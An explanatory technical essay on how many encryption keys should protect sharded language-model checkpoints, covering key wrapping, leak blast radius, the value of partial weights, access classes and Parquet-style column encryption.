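# How many encryption keys should protect a sharded model checkpoint

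## Sharded checkpoints and the keys that encrypt them

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model's state at one training step. For a large language model, it holds terabytes of numbers. These are the weights, which are what the model has learned, and, during training, the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to continue from the same point. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so developers who keep a model private encrypt its checkpoints in storage. They then have to guard keys of typically 32 bytes each instead of terabytes of data, and they must decide how many keys to use. A single key can cover a whole checkpoint, or each of the checkpoint's several hundred thousand arrays can have its own key, with further keys to encrypt those keys. The choice affects how much a thief can read with one stolen key, how finely the developer can divide access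 among staff and machines, and how many requests reach the service that holds the keys.

### How a training job writes a checkpoint

The weights are stored as tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, such as a single weight matrix. A large model does not fit in the memory of one processor, so training software spreads the tensors over hundreds or thousands of processors, keeping some whole and cutting others into pieces. Each training process (a "rank" in the software's documentation) has pieces of many tensors, and the part of the checkpoint that it holds and writes is its shard.

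The weights are the smaller part of what a training job saves. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes ByteDance's checkpointing system, lists three other arrays saved with them: a 32-bit copy of the weights, and the momentum and variance that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, tracks for every weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined size of those three as about 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. The two-byte weights that the processors compute with bring the total to 14 bytes per parameter. The job also saves a comparatively small amount of state from CPU memory, such as the step number and the position in the training data.

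Sending all this through one machine would take too long, so the processes write their shards in parallel. In NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide*, each process independently writes its own slice of the optimiser state to shared storage. The PyTorch training framework's *Distributed Checkpoint* library (2022) produces at least one file per process plus a metadata file. ByteDance's system writes separate files per process for weights, optimiser state and the rest. Its global metadata file records, for every piece of every tensor, the tensor's name, the piece's place in the full array, and its byte offset and length within a file. A later job can use that record to reshard the checkpoint, that is, load it onto a different number or arrangement of processors.

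Saving is slow even in parallel. Before the new system, Wan and colleagues saw it take an average of 200 seconds for a 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs, far longer than one training step. PyTorch's library can therefore copy the state into CPU memory, then write it out from a background thread while training continues. Encryption can run in that thread too.

Shard boundaries do not always match tensor boundaries. Some training schemes flatten the optimiser state of many tensors into one long row of numbers and cut it into equal lengths, regardless of where each tensor ends. Wan and colleagues give the example of a tensor with three rows and two columns that is split into two pieces of three numbers each, neither of them a rectangle. A key for one tensor may therefore have to decrypt bytes in several shards, while a shard's key decrypts fragments of many tensors.

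Serving, meaning running the model for users, requires only the weights. To export them, the developer runs a job that gathers the pieces into whole tensors, drops the optimiser state and writes a new, much smaller set of files. These are often in safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes a safetensors file as a short text header followed by raw data. The examples in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation load a single tensor or a slice of one, which suits a server whose processors each need only their own share of the weights.

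### One file from write to read

A 55 GB file from a training checkpoint can have its own data key, which is the key that encrypts the weights. The data key is symmetric, meaning the same 32 bytes encrypt and decrypt the file, so the developer cannot store it unencrypted beside the file. A second key therefore encrypts the data key. A key used only to encrypt other keys is called a key-encrypting key (KEK), and encrypting a key with it is called wrapping. The KEK also needs protection, and the chain of keys ends at a root key.

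The root key stays inside a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and encrypts or decrypts small inputs for authorised callers, or inside the hardware security module (HSM) behind it, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them internally. A KMS typically accepts a few kilobytes per request, so the 55 GB cannot go through it. Only the data key does:

1. The writing process asks the KMS for a new data key. The KMS generates one, wraps it under the KEK, and returns both the plain and the wrapped form.
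2. The process encrypts the file with the plain data key and sends the result to storage.
3. It saves the wrapped key next to the file or in a key manifest, the authenticated record of which key opens which part of a checkpoint, and erases the plain key from memory.
4. Later, a reader fetches the file and the wrapped key, and sends the wrapped key to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks that the reader has permission, unwraps the data key and returns it. If the KEK is itself in storage under the root key, the HSM unwraps the KEK first.
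6. The reader decrypts the file on its own machine.

When the developer replaces the KEK, the KMS rewraps the data key by unwrapping it with the old KEK and wrapping it with the new one. The 55 GB of encrypted data do not change. The smallest systems use the root key to wrap data keys directly, while larger ones put one or more layers of KEKs in between.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same pattern to exported weights, using a format that extends safetensors. Each tensor gets a random data key, a single master key wraps all the data keys, and the file's header stores the wrapped keys. To open a file whose master key is held remotely, the reader sends the header and measurements of its own machine to a key broker, a service that releases a key after checking such evidence. The broker returns the master key itself, and the reader unwraps the data keys locally.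 This takes one key release however many tensors the file contains, but it exposes the master key in the reader's memory, where a root key in an HSM would never go.

The cipher has to detect tampering as well as hide the data. Authenticated encryption, commonly AES-GCM, encrypts the data using a key and a nonce (a number that must not repeat under the same key) and produces ciphertext and a short tag. If anyone alters even one bit of the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The tag can also cover unencrypted context called associated data, such as a checkpoint ID and a position, which must match for decryption to succeed. If an attacker with write access to storage replaces a block with one from last month's checkpoint, encrypted under the same key, decryption fails because the reader supplies this month's ID. Zhu and colleagues get similar protection by digitally signing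 a header that lists the nonce, tag and location of every encrypted tensor, so a tensor moved elsewhere no longer matches its signed entry.

### Key coverage, segment size and access

"Fine-grained encryption" can refer to any of three quantities, which can differ considerably within one design. Key coverage is how much data one data key encrypts. Segment size is how much data the software encrypts and authenticates as a unit, with one nonce and one tag. Access granularity is the size of the smallest set of weights that the developer can let some readers decrypt but not others. A set of weights that the same readers may decrypt is an access class.

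Small segments do not require many keys. If one data key covers a 14 TB checkpoint split into 2 MiB segments, there are about 6.7 million segments, and a reader can decrypt and verify any of them alone. A server that needs one 29 MB weight matrix fetches only 14 or 15 segments, but the key it holds can decrypt all 14 TB.

Using many keys also doesn't divide access by itself. When Zhu and colleagues encrypted Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 707 tensors, they gave each tensor its own data key, but anyone with the master key could open all 707. They say the design provides fine-grained access control, but in the format they describe, key release is decided once per master key. Giving readers access to different tensors in the same file would require wrapping those tensors' data keys under different key-encryption keys (KEKs) and attaching a policy to each.

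The three quantities constrain one another. Each segment is encrypted under one data key, so it cannot be larger than the key's coverage. Anyone who holds a data key can decrypt everything it covers, so an access class must consist of all the data covered by one or more keys, unless a trusted service decrypts the data and releases only part of it.

Encryption speed matters little when choosing the number of keys, because encryption time depends mainly on the number of bytes. When Zhu and colleagues profiled saving a tensor of roughly 300 MiB, encryption took 0.046 seconds, while copying the tensor in memory beforehand took 0.165 seconds.

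### The four options and an example model

One data key can cover a tensor, a shard, a file or a whole checkpoint. The hypothetical model below helps quantify these options.

The model has one trillion parameters in 60 layers and uses a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains 384 parallel sub-networks, called experts, only a few of which run on any given piece of text. Each expert has three matrices, so the experts account for 60 × 384 × 3 = 69,120 tensors. Attention, routing and embeddings bring the total to about 70,000. During training, the checkpoint also stores a 32-bit copy, the momentum and the variance for each tensor, which brings the total to about 280,000. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint is 14 TB.

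The job writes each checkpoint as 2,048 shards, one per process, and merges them eight at a time into 256 files, as a cluster might do if each server had eight processors. The merging is an assumption, since PyTorch's library as documented would leave at least 2,048 files. The developer keeps 2,000 checkpoints in each of three regions, so storage holds 2,000 × 256 × 3 = 1,536,000 objects. Keeping that many is plausible. ByteDance preserves all its checkpoint files for traceability and moves the older ones to cheaper disks, according to Wan and colleagues. The developer also has a 2 TB serving export, at two bytes per parameter, in 200 files.

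| Option | One data key covers | Data keys per training checkpoint | Average data per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per tensor | one named array, wherever its pieces lie | 280,000 | 50 MB |
| Per shard | everything one process wrote | 2,048 | 6.8 GB |
| Per file | one stored object, here eight shards | 256 | 55 GB |
| Per checkpoint | all weights and optimiser state at one step | 1 | 14 TB |

The serving export would use 70,000 keys with one per tensor, 200 with one per file, or a single key for the whole export. It has no training shards because the export job has already put the tensors back together.

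Disk space is not a reason to avoid the largest key count. Zhu and colleagues measured about 0.25 KB of extra header per encrypted tensor, so 280,000 wrapped keys, with their nonces and tags, would add about 70 MB to 14 TB of data.

### How the example compares with published models

The example's shape is close to that of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base*, a trillion-parameter model with 61 layers, 60 of which have 384 experts each. Its published dimensions imply expert matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 14.7 million parameters each. Together, 69,120 of these matrices have 1.01 trillion parameters, so the tensor count is consistent with the parameter count. Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code* page lists the same parameter and layer totals for a newer model in the series.

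The optimiser state is less certain. Moonshot trained K2 with Muon, which normally stores momentum but no variance. Without the variance, the example would shrink to roughly 10 TB and 210,000 tensors. Developers rarely publish optimiser state, so the 14 TB figure is an estimate from bytes per parameter, not a total from a public file listing.

Exports are easier to check. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A copy on Hugging Face occupies 1.56 TB, in weight files numbered up to 96 and mostly about 17 GB each. This is smaller than the example's export, although K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, because K3 stores its weights in a 4-bit format, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. The copy averages 0.56 bytes per parameter. Some models still use two bytes per parameter. SGLang's *Ling-2.5-1T* deployment guide describes a trillion-parameter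 model in BF16, a 16-bit format, which implies 2 TB. The example's 200 files are a little high but plausible, since a copy of the trillion-parameter Ling-1T on Hugging Face has 155.

The tensor count is the least stable number because it depends on the file format as well as the architecture. K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each, so by the example's reckoning it should have about 247,000 expert matrices. The Hugging Face user runrunway, in *Kimi-K3-REAP-384experts*, a cut-down version of the model, gives the original's total as 497,220 tensors, because the 4-bit format stores every matrix as two tensors, one of packed weights and one of scaling factors. One key per tensor would then mean about one key for every 3 MB. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3 Q2 K t158 MTPLX*, a user's repackaging of K3, instead stacks all the experts in a layer into six tensors, 552 for the whole model. Anyone planning a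 key per tensor therefore has to count the tensors in the format they actually use.

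## What an attacker gains from one leaked key

The usual argument for encrypting only a little data with each key is that a thief who gets one key can read very little. A key's blast radius is all the data encrypted under it and under every key below it in the hierarchy, limited to ciphertext that the attacker can also obtain. That limit can matter more than the key, because someone who finds a data key in a crash report but cannot read the storage has nothing to decrypt. An attacker with a key-encryption key (KEK) also needs the wrapped data keys to decrypt the weights, but these are usually stored next to the weight files, where anyone who can copy the files can copy the keys too.

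### Blast radius in bytes

The sizes below are for the example model and assume the worst case, an attacker who can copy everything in storage.

| Leaked key | What it opens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Data key for one tensor | One array at one training step | 50 MB on average |
| Data key for one shard | Everything one process wrote at that step | 6.8 GB |
| Data key for one file | Eight shards | 55 GB |
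| Data key for one checkpoint, or a KEK over all its data keys | All weights and optimiser state at that step | 14 TB |
| KEK over one region | 2,000 checkpoints | 28 PB |
| Root key over all three regions | 6,000 stored checkpoints, plus the serving exports | 84 PB |

If the three regions hold copies of the same 2,000 checkpoints, only 28 PB of the data is distinct, and one region's KEK already opens all of it.

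The amount of data a leaked key decrypts is a poor measure of what an attacker gains. More than half of a training checkpoint is Adam's momentum and variance, which are no use for running the model. The 32-bit copy of the weights is useful, because rounding it reproduces the 16-bit weights. A tensor's weights therefore stay secret only if the keys to both copies do. The serving export is a seventh of the size of a training checkpoint, but its key decrypts the entire usable model.

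A usable model can be much smaller still. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed the open model Qwen2-1.5B to 1.15 bits per parameter, then repaired it by training on 1 billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the ability came from the compressed weights. At 1.15 bits each, the example's trillion parameters would take about 144 GB, a hundredth of one training checkpoint. This estimate extrapolates far from a small model, but larger models looked easier to compress in their tests. A developer who keeps a heavily compressed copy should guard its key as carefully as the key to the full export.

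### Leaked keys and stolen credentials

An attacker with a data key can use it without contacting the KMS again. Replacing the KEK and rewrapping the data key does not help, because the data key stays the same. The developer has to re-encrypt the data under a new key and delete the old ciphertext, and even that is too late if the attacker has already copied the old ciphertext. Splitting the checkpoint among more data keys does help in this case, because each key decrypts less of it.

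Multiple data keys do not help if the KEK leaks. An ordinary computer can unwrap 280,000 data keys in about a second, so it makes little difference whether the KEK protects one data key or all 280,000. A KEK that never leaves an HSM is hard to steal, whereas the master key in the format from Zhu and colleagues is exposed in every reader's memory. Replacing a leaked KEK has the same weakness as replacing a data key, because the attacker may have copied the old wrapped keys.

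An attacker with stolen credentials never sees the KEK, but can pose as a legitimate reader and have the KMS unwrap any data key that reader is permitted to unwrap. One key per tensor forces the attacker to send 280,000 requests instead of one, but the real reader sends just as many whenever it loads the checkpoint, so the theft can look like an ordinary load. At 1,000 requests per second, it would take less than five minutes. The developer has a log of the requests and can revoke the credentials, which stops further unwrapping but does not recover the keys already released. Narrowing the reader's permissions would reduce how much data is exposed, but using more data keys alone would not.

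### Keys that leak together

A designer can compare key layouts by their expected loss:

$$L = \sum_k p_k \, V(B_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that key $k$ leaks in a given period, $B_k$ is its blast radius, and $V$ is the value of the data within that radius.

Using many keys instead of one does not by itself lower the expected loss. Suppose the 2 TB serving export is worth 1 unit and each key has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year. With a single key, the expected annual loss is 0.001. With 70,000 keys, about 70 leak in an average year, and if each opens 1/70,000 of the value, the expected loss is again 0.001. The difference is that the developer now almost certainly loses about 0.1% of the value each year, instead of having a 0.1% chance of losing all of it.

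Finer keys reduce the expected loss if each one is less likely to leak than the single key was, perhaps because fewer machines handle it. They also reduce it if small parts of a model are worth less than their proportional share, as when 70 scattered tensors are worth almost nothing. The benefit in the second case depends largely on whether the keys leak independently. If they do, a thief almost never collects enough of them to run the model. If one incident exposes all 70,000, the thief gets the whole model, so the designer should count that incident once in the expected loss, with its own probability and the value of everything it opens.

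Keys on a serving host leak together, because a server that loads the whole export needs all 70,000 data keys in memory, at least briefly. Afterwards the server holds the decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls it no longer needs the keys. The threat model in Brown and colleagues assumes such an attacker, who has compromised the inference server and can already read the unencrypted weights. Encryption in storage does not protect against that attacker, however the developer arranges the keys.

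Let $h$ be the yearly chance that someone takes over such a host and $q$ the chance that a key leaks by itself, for example in a log file. With one key, the expected loss is roughly $(h + q)V$. If each key instead protects a very small fragment that is worthless on its own, the expected loss falls to roughly $hV$. If $h$ is ten times $q$, splitting the key removes at most about 9% of the loss. That ratio is invented, and a developer with well-defended hosts and careless logging would gain more from splitting the key.

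Separate keys help more on training servers. In the example, each of 256 servers writes one file and needs only that file's key. An attacker who takes over one server can decrypt the 55 GB that server wrote to each checkpoint. With a single checkpoint key, they could decrypt all 14 TB if they could also read the other servers' files. Using more than one key per file adds no protection here, because all the keys on the server leak together. A key per tensor may be worse. If the job splits each tensor across eight servers, all eight need that tensor's key, so the keys on one server could decrypt up to eight files' worth of data, about 440 GB. Even file keys limit the attacker less than these figures suggest, because some training schemes pass every layer's weights through every server at each step.

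### What part of a model is worth

The number of bytes stolen would be a good measure of the loss if a hundredth of a model's weights had a hundredth of its value. Research on shrinking models comes close to testing this. Researchers delete parts of a working model, often retrain what is left, and measure what it can still do. They have an advantage over a thief because they can usually use the intact model to choose which parts to delete.

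*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and other models of similar or smaller size. It then trained the cut-down models on answers written by the intact ones, which a thief could collect through the developer's public service. The repaired Llama kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required a written answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the intact Llama got 79.3% right and the cut-down version 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's practice problems raised that to only 51.5%.

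Most of these repairs used a single 80 GB GPU, and a thief might have far more computing power. Some evidence suggests that this would not be enough. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public model whose makers removed half of Llama's layers and retrained the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After a further round of training, it scored 49.2% of the baseline on GSM8K. Minitron's makers reported better results after several more training stages, so a determined thief could probably do better too.

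A single missing layer can impair a model that reasons at length. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) examines s1.1-7B, a model that normally does better when it thinks for longer. Removing one layer noticeably weakened the gain from longer thinking, and removing two almost eliminated it.

Some layers matter much more than others. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated about 53,000 cut-down versions of four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly removing layers two at a time. Each model had three to five critical pairs, usually the first ones, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. When the best choice of 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers was removed and the gaps were patched, perplexity rose from 13.7 to 35.1, which left the model badly damaged but not useless.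 The patch is a linear map fitted to the intact model's internal activity, which a thief with only part of the weights could not measure.

A thief who cannot choose which layers are missing may still have a model that does reasonably well on easy tests. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that removing randomly chosen blocks was sometimes competitive with removing carefully chosen ones, when a quarter of the model was removed and the rest was retrained on each test's own training set. A larger model probably helps the thief too. *DeltaLLM* (2025) reports larger losses from layer removal in the small model Phi 3.5 than an earlier study found in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Results for 8-billion-parameter models may therefore overstate the damage to a trillion-parameter model.

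The example is a mixture-of-experts model, and for these models there is clearer evidence that a thief could use part of the weights. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) removed half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and from Kimi-K2, which the example resembles. Without retraining, the models lost at most 2% on code generation. Multiple-choice scores fell further and depended on which half the researchers kept. Experts hold nearly all of Kimi-K2's parameters, so about half of its weights were enough to keep nearly all of its coding performance.

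Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to delete by measuring how much each one contributed, so a model missing a random half could do worse. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives some indication of how much worse. It used a similar selection to delete experts from a model with 512 per layer, then tested the model on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. With a quarter of the experts gone, the model solved the puzzle in 87 of 246 attempts, against 78 for the intact model, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper also reports that a list that drops a quarter of the experts loses 24.9% of the routing decisions on these puzzles, almost exactly what a random quarter would lose, so the deleted experts were not simply idle. Deeper cuts by a single criterion did lower accuracy.

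Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, ran a test that more closely resembles theft. They hid some layers of five models, from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and simulated an attacker who has all the other weights, knows the architecture and can query the complete model. The attacker fills the hidden layers with random numbers and retrains the model on 51,000 examples. When only the last of Llama2-70B's 80 layers was hidden, the copy recovered 77.9% of the original's performance, averaged over the benchmarks. When the first layers were hidden, which hold at most 2.5% of the parameters, it recovered 21.9%, about the same as the 22.8% when everything was hidden.

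Even that 21.9% overstates what the attacker has, because it comes almost entirely from tests where guessing earns points. The copy scored zero or close to it on code, maths and trivia. When Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on Llama2-7B with more data (500,000 examples), recovery rose from 86.5% to 96.9% with the last layer hidden, but only from 25.3% to 25.8% with the first layer hidden. An attacker with 98.75% of the weights may thus have most of the model, while one with 97.5% may have almost nothing, at least until someone finds a better attack or spends far more on retraining.

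*TT-SEAL* (2026) reports that encrypting about half the weights of the image classifier ResNet-18 protected it as well as encrypting all of them. After compression had removed the model's redundancy, however, encrypting even more than 90% of the weights gave less protection than encrypting all of them. Fragments that cannot run can also save an attacker money. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) reports that an attacker who had recovered only the lower layers of a ResNet-18 could train an equivalent model at lower cost than from scratch.

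In the expected-loss sum, it seems reasonable to count a leak of a few scattered tensors as almost no loss, since the example has 69,120 expert matrices. An incident that exposes half the experts along with the attention, routing and embedding tensors should count as losing most of the model. Fine-grained data keys protect well against scattered leaks but do little against compromised hosts, leaked KEKs and stolen credentials, which cause most of the large incidents.

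### Encrypting only selected tensors

If a few layers matter so much, a developer might encrypt only those. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that users could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model and still get "strong confidentiality guarantees with minimal overhead". They cite research on pruning and low-precision storage in which a small fraction of the weights carried most of a model's predictive power.

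Their own experiment measures only how much encryption slows saving. They encrypted random subsets of the 399 tensors in Qwen3-8B and found that encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the saving time. They did not try to rebuild the encrypted tensors from the readable ones. The research they cite does not show whether an attacker could, because a weight can be essential to a model and still be easy to replace. Llama2-70B, for instance, needs its last layer, yet 51,000 examples were enough to train a fairly good substitute.

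Even a failed attempt at retraining would be weak evidence that the encrypted weights are safe. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes releasing a model with some weights replaced by numbers derived from them. In its experiments, attackers reset the protected weights and tried to relearn them from labelled data, but the resulting models were much less accurate than the originals. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack that skips retraining and calculates the hidden weights from the released numbers. The attack took less than ten minutes on a 13-billion-parameter model and cost no more than $0.22 for any model tested. Ordinary encryption releases no such numbers, but a developer who encrypts only some tensors can make a similar mistake by leaving a 32-bit copy or last week's version of an encrypted tensor readable.

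Partial encryption is sound in one case that Zhu and colleagues have in mind, where a developer fine-tunes an open model, changes only some of its tensors and encrypts all of those. Everything left readable is then already public. For a model trained from scratch, partial encryption saves too little time to justify the risk.

### Why one key per checkpoint contains little

A leaked data key for one checkpoint decrypts one part in 2,000 of a region's data, but it may give the attacker almost all of that data's value, because the checkpoints before and after it contain nearly the same model.

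Compression researchers have measured how similar neighbouring checkpoints are, hoping to store only the differences. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) covers more than 28 TiB of public checkpoints from six models. Most bits flip between early steps, but the changes to the weights shrink as training converges. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) takes the bitwise difference between consecutive 16-bit checkpoints of Amber, an open model. Late in training, that difference compresses to as little as 38% of its original size.

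At 38%, the files clearly differ. Most of what remains is in the mantissas, the digits that set a number's exact value within its rough size, which compressed only to between 69% and 92%. A company has to keep the mantissas to restore a checkpoint exactly, but a thief can ignore small changes in them because a model that differs slightly in every weight usually behaves much the same.

The old weights also help predict the changes. *ULPack* (2026) compares 2.47 billion weights from the BLOOM language model at steps 90,000 and 91,000. Knowing only the rough size of an old weight removes 20.2% of the uncertainty about how many bits its change needs. Checkpoints can be compressed much further if some loss of detail is acceptable. *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* (2025) shrinks checkpoints of the small model Pythia-410M, saved every 1,000 steps, about 90-fold, and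 training could still resume from them. An earlier step that discards detail apparently contributes to that reduction.

The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints also weakens per-file keys. Suppose each file key in the example has an independent 1% chance of leaking. A thief could then open, on average, two or three of the 256 files in any single checkpoint. But if the file layout stays the same, file 17 from one checkpoint can replace file 17 from a neighbour. Over 100 neighbouring checkpoints, the chance of getting at least one version of a given file is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so the thief could fill about 162 of the 256 places on average. It is uncertain how well a model assembled from different training steps would run, and compression ratios don't measure this. It would probably run worse if the checkpoints came from early in training, when the weights still change quickly.

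Separate keys limit the damage from a leak when checkpoints differ substantially. A key from the first weeks of training decrypts a much weaker model than the final one, and a key from before a long round of further training does not expose what that round added. A developer could get most of this benefit by changing keys at each major stage of training. Within a stage, a new key for every checkpoint adds little protection against someone who wants a working copy of the model.

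## Which readers need only part of the weights, and how keys enforce it

Narrower permissions limit what a thief can do with stolen credentials, but a developer can narrow them only for readers that don't need the whole model. A language model produces each word by passing data through all its layers, so a system that runs it needs nearly all the weights, though not always on one machine. An access class requires a set of tensors with its own group of readers that stays the same for months, and few sets meet that requirement.

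### What each reader needs

| Reader | What it decrypts in the example | Stable enough for an access class? |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming training job | The 14 TB checkpoint | Yes, for the job as a whole |
| Full serving replica | The 2 TB export | Yes |
| One of four hosts in a pipeline | 15 layers, about 500 GB | Only while the layout stays fixed |
| One of eight hosts sharing the experts | About 250 GB of experts, plus common tensors | Rarely |
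| Fine-tuning job with an adapter | The 2 TB export and its own small adapter | Yes, as two classes |
| Interpretability researcher | Anything from one tensor to the whole model | No |
| Outside hosting partner | The 2 TB export, inside approved software only | Yes |

Optimiser state is the easiest part to separate because serving never uses it. A developer gets most of the benefit by exporting the weights to separate files. The developer can then let serving hosts unwrap the keys to those files but not the keys to the 6,000 stored training checkpoints. Someone who steals serving credentials could decrypt the current model but not the checkpoints, which may include versions from before the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests.

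Separating optimiser state inside a training checkpoint achieves less. A job that evaluates each checkpoint needs only the 2 TB of 16-bit weights, and hiding the 4 TB 32-bit copy from it gains nothing. Withholding the other 8 TB, the momentum and variance, makes it harder for a thief to continue the training run but does little else. It also requires separate data keys for weights and optimiser state. Each of the example's 256 files holds both under one key, so the developer would need a second key per file, or 512 keys in all.

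A resuming training job needs all 14 TB, but each of its servers needs only a part. If the job restarts on the same 256 servers in the same arrangement, each server needs only the key to its own file. After resharding, a server may need pieces from several files. Because the files a server needs can change between runs, limiting each server to its own files requires the software that launches the job to also grant each server its permissions for that run. Otherwise, the smallest reader with fixed needs is the whole job.

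Serving hosts that divide a model among themselves have the same problem. In pipeline parallelism, each host runs a block of consecutive layers. If four hosts share a 60-layer model, the first has layers 1 to 15 and the second has 16 to 30. If the developer later spreads the model over six hosts, the second needs layers 11 to 20, which fall in two of the old blocks. Making each layer its own class avoids this, because a new layout then changes only which hosts may unwrap each layer's key, but it takes about 60 classes. Limiting each host to its own layers could be worthwhile, because a quarter of the layers is close to useless alone. However, the hosts in one deployment usually run the same software under the same account, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one would probably let them into the others.

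In expert parallelism, the hosts divide the experts instead. Each of eight hosts would hold 48 of the 384 experts in every layer, or 8,640 matrices, and usually the attention and routing tensors. Serving software may copy busy experts to more hosts and move them as traffic changes, so a fixed list of tensors per host soon goes out of date. Giving every expert its own class would still work when experts move, but it would require 23,040 classes. It seems more sensible to treat the whole deployment as one reader.

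An adapter is a small set of extra matrices that a fine-tuning job trains while the original weights stay fixed. In the common low-rank form, an adapter of rank $r$ for an $m \times n$ matrix has $r(m+n)$ parameters. At rank 16, the adapter for one of the example's 7,168 by 2,048 expert matrices has 147,456 parameters, about 1% of the matrix's 14.7 million. An adapter makes a good access class because it has a clear owner and its own file. But the job still has to read the full base model, and keeping the adapter separate doesn't stop the job's owner from copying the base. If the owner merges the adapter into the base weights, the result is another complete model, which the developer should restrict at least as tightly as the base.

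Interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally, are the hardest to fit into a class. Someone tracing how one attention layer develops may want the same few tensors from hundreds of checkpoints, then a different layer the next month. Temporary permission for named tensors suits this work better than a permanent class. Even a small grant deserves some care if it includes the first layers, which Huang and colleagues found very hard to replace. Someone recording the model's internal activity has to run the whole model, but the developer can run it as a service that returns the recorded activity, so the researcher needs no weight keys.

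An outside hosting partner that runs the whole model on its own machines needs the whole export, but the developer doesn't want the partner's staff to see any of it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the duties in this case. The model provider decides which software may run the model, and a separate key-release authority gives keys only to machines that prove they are running that software. The platform operator controls the servers, network and storage. The other parties rely on it to keep the service available, but don't trust it with unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of decrypted memory. The access policy therefore grants access to a particular build of the serving software, regardless of which company hosts it.

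### Access depends on who may unwrap

A data key's readers are the people and machines that can get it unwrapped, including anyone who holds the key above it. Two data keys are in the same access class when they have the same readers, so there can be fewer classes than data keys but never more. If 280,000 data keys sit under one master key, everyone who can unwrap one can unwrap them all, so they form one class. Two data keys under two KEKs with different readers form two classes.

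The format from Zhu and colleagues has one class per file for this reason, even though its header can include detailed access rules in Rego, a policy language. The key broker applies the remote rules, but it can only release or withhold the master key, so it could not enforce a rule about a single tensor.

The format's local rules are weaker still, because they run in the loading software on the reader's machine. A reader who has the master key can use a loader that skips them. The standard loader decrypts only the tensors a program requests, which saves time and memory but does not restrict access, since the program can request any tensor.

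A developer who wants to separate two classes of reader in this format can write two files, each with its own master key and rules, such as one for the base model and one for an adapter. This requires no additional layer of keys, regardless of how many keys each tensor has.

### Column keys in Parquet

Data engineers have long had a similar problem with tables, where many analysts are allowed to see a customer's purchases but only a few are allowed to see the customer's salary. The closest mature precedent for encrypting parts of a checkpoint is *Parquet Modular Encryption*, a specification for Apache Parquet, a widely used file format that stores tables column by column. It lets a writer give each column its own key, use one key for several columns, or leave a column unencrypted.

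The software separately encrypts each page of column values, each index, and the footer, which describes the rest of the file. To read one column, a program decrypts the footer, uses it to find the column's pages, then fetches those pages and decrypts them with the column's key. It doesn't need the keys to the other columns. The file can store key metadata for each column, such as a wrapped data key and the name of the master key that unwraps it. The KMS controls who may have that key, so the Parquet format works with any set of access rules.

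The parts correspond closely to those of an encrypted checkpoint:

| Parquet | Checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Column | Tensor, or a group of tensors with the same readers |
| Page | Segment |
| Footer | File header or key manifest |
| Column key metadata | Wrapped data key and the name of its KEK |

Parquet also protects metadata, which a checkpoint designer could overlook. A file's footer lists column names and can include statistics about the values, so a reader without the salary key might still learn something about salaries. When a column and the footer have different keys, Parquet therefore encrypts that column's description under the column's own key. It can also encrypt the whole footer, which hides the names of the encrypted columns. The tensor format from Zhu and colleagues leaves names, shapes and data types readable, so anyone who copies the file can learn much of the model's architecture.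 That may be harmful unless the architecture is already public.

Parquet can instead leave the footer readable and sign it, so that old software can read the unencrypted columns and fails with an error on the encrypted ones. This would also suit a fine-tuned open model whose developer encrypts only the changed tensors.

The comparison with Parquet fails in two ways. The less important, a technical one, is that Parquet identifies each column's position with a two-byte number in the associated data, which allows at most 65,536 values. The serving export's 70,000 tensors therefore would not fit in one file as separate columns, although they would fit easily across 200 files.

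The more important difference is how people use the data. An analyst can do useful work on a table without the salary column, and the list of people allowed to see salaries changes slowly. A model with a missing layer barely works, and no one has a job that requires access to one of the model's experts but forbids access to another. Parquet is good evidence that a file can hold parts under different keys and still allow selective reads, but it is much weaker evidence for giving each of 280,000 tensors its own key.

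### A separate KEK for each class

The simplest way to enforce a class is to give it a KEK of its own in the KMS and let only that class's readers use it. In the rule language of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, the policy on the serving KEK could contain this statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/serving-host"},
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*"
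}
```

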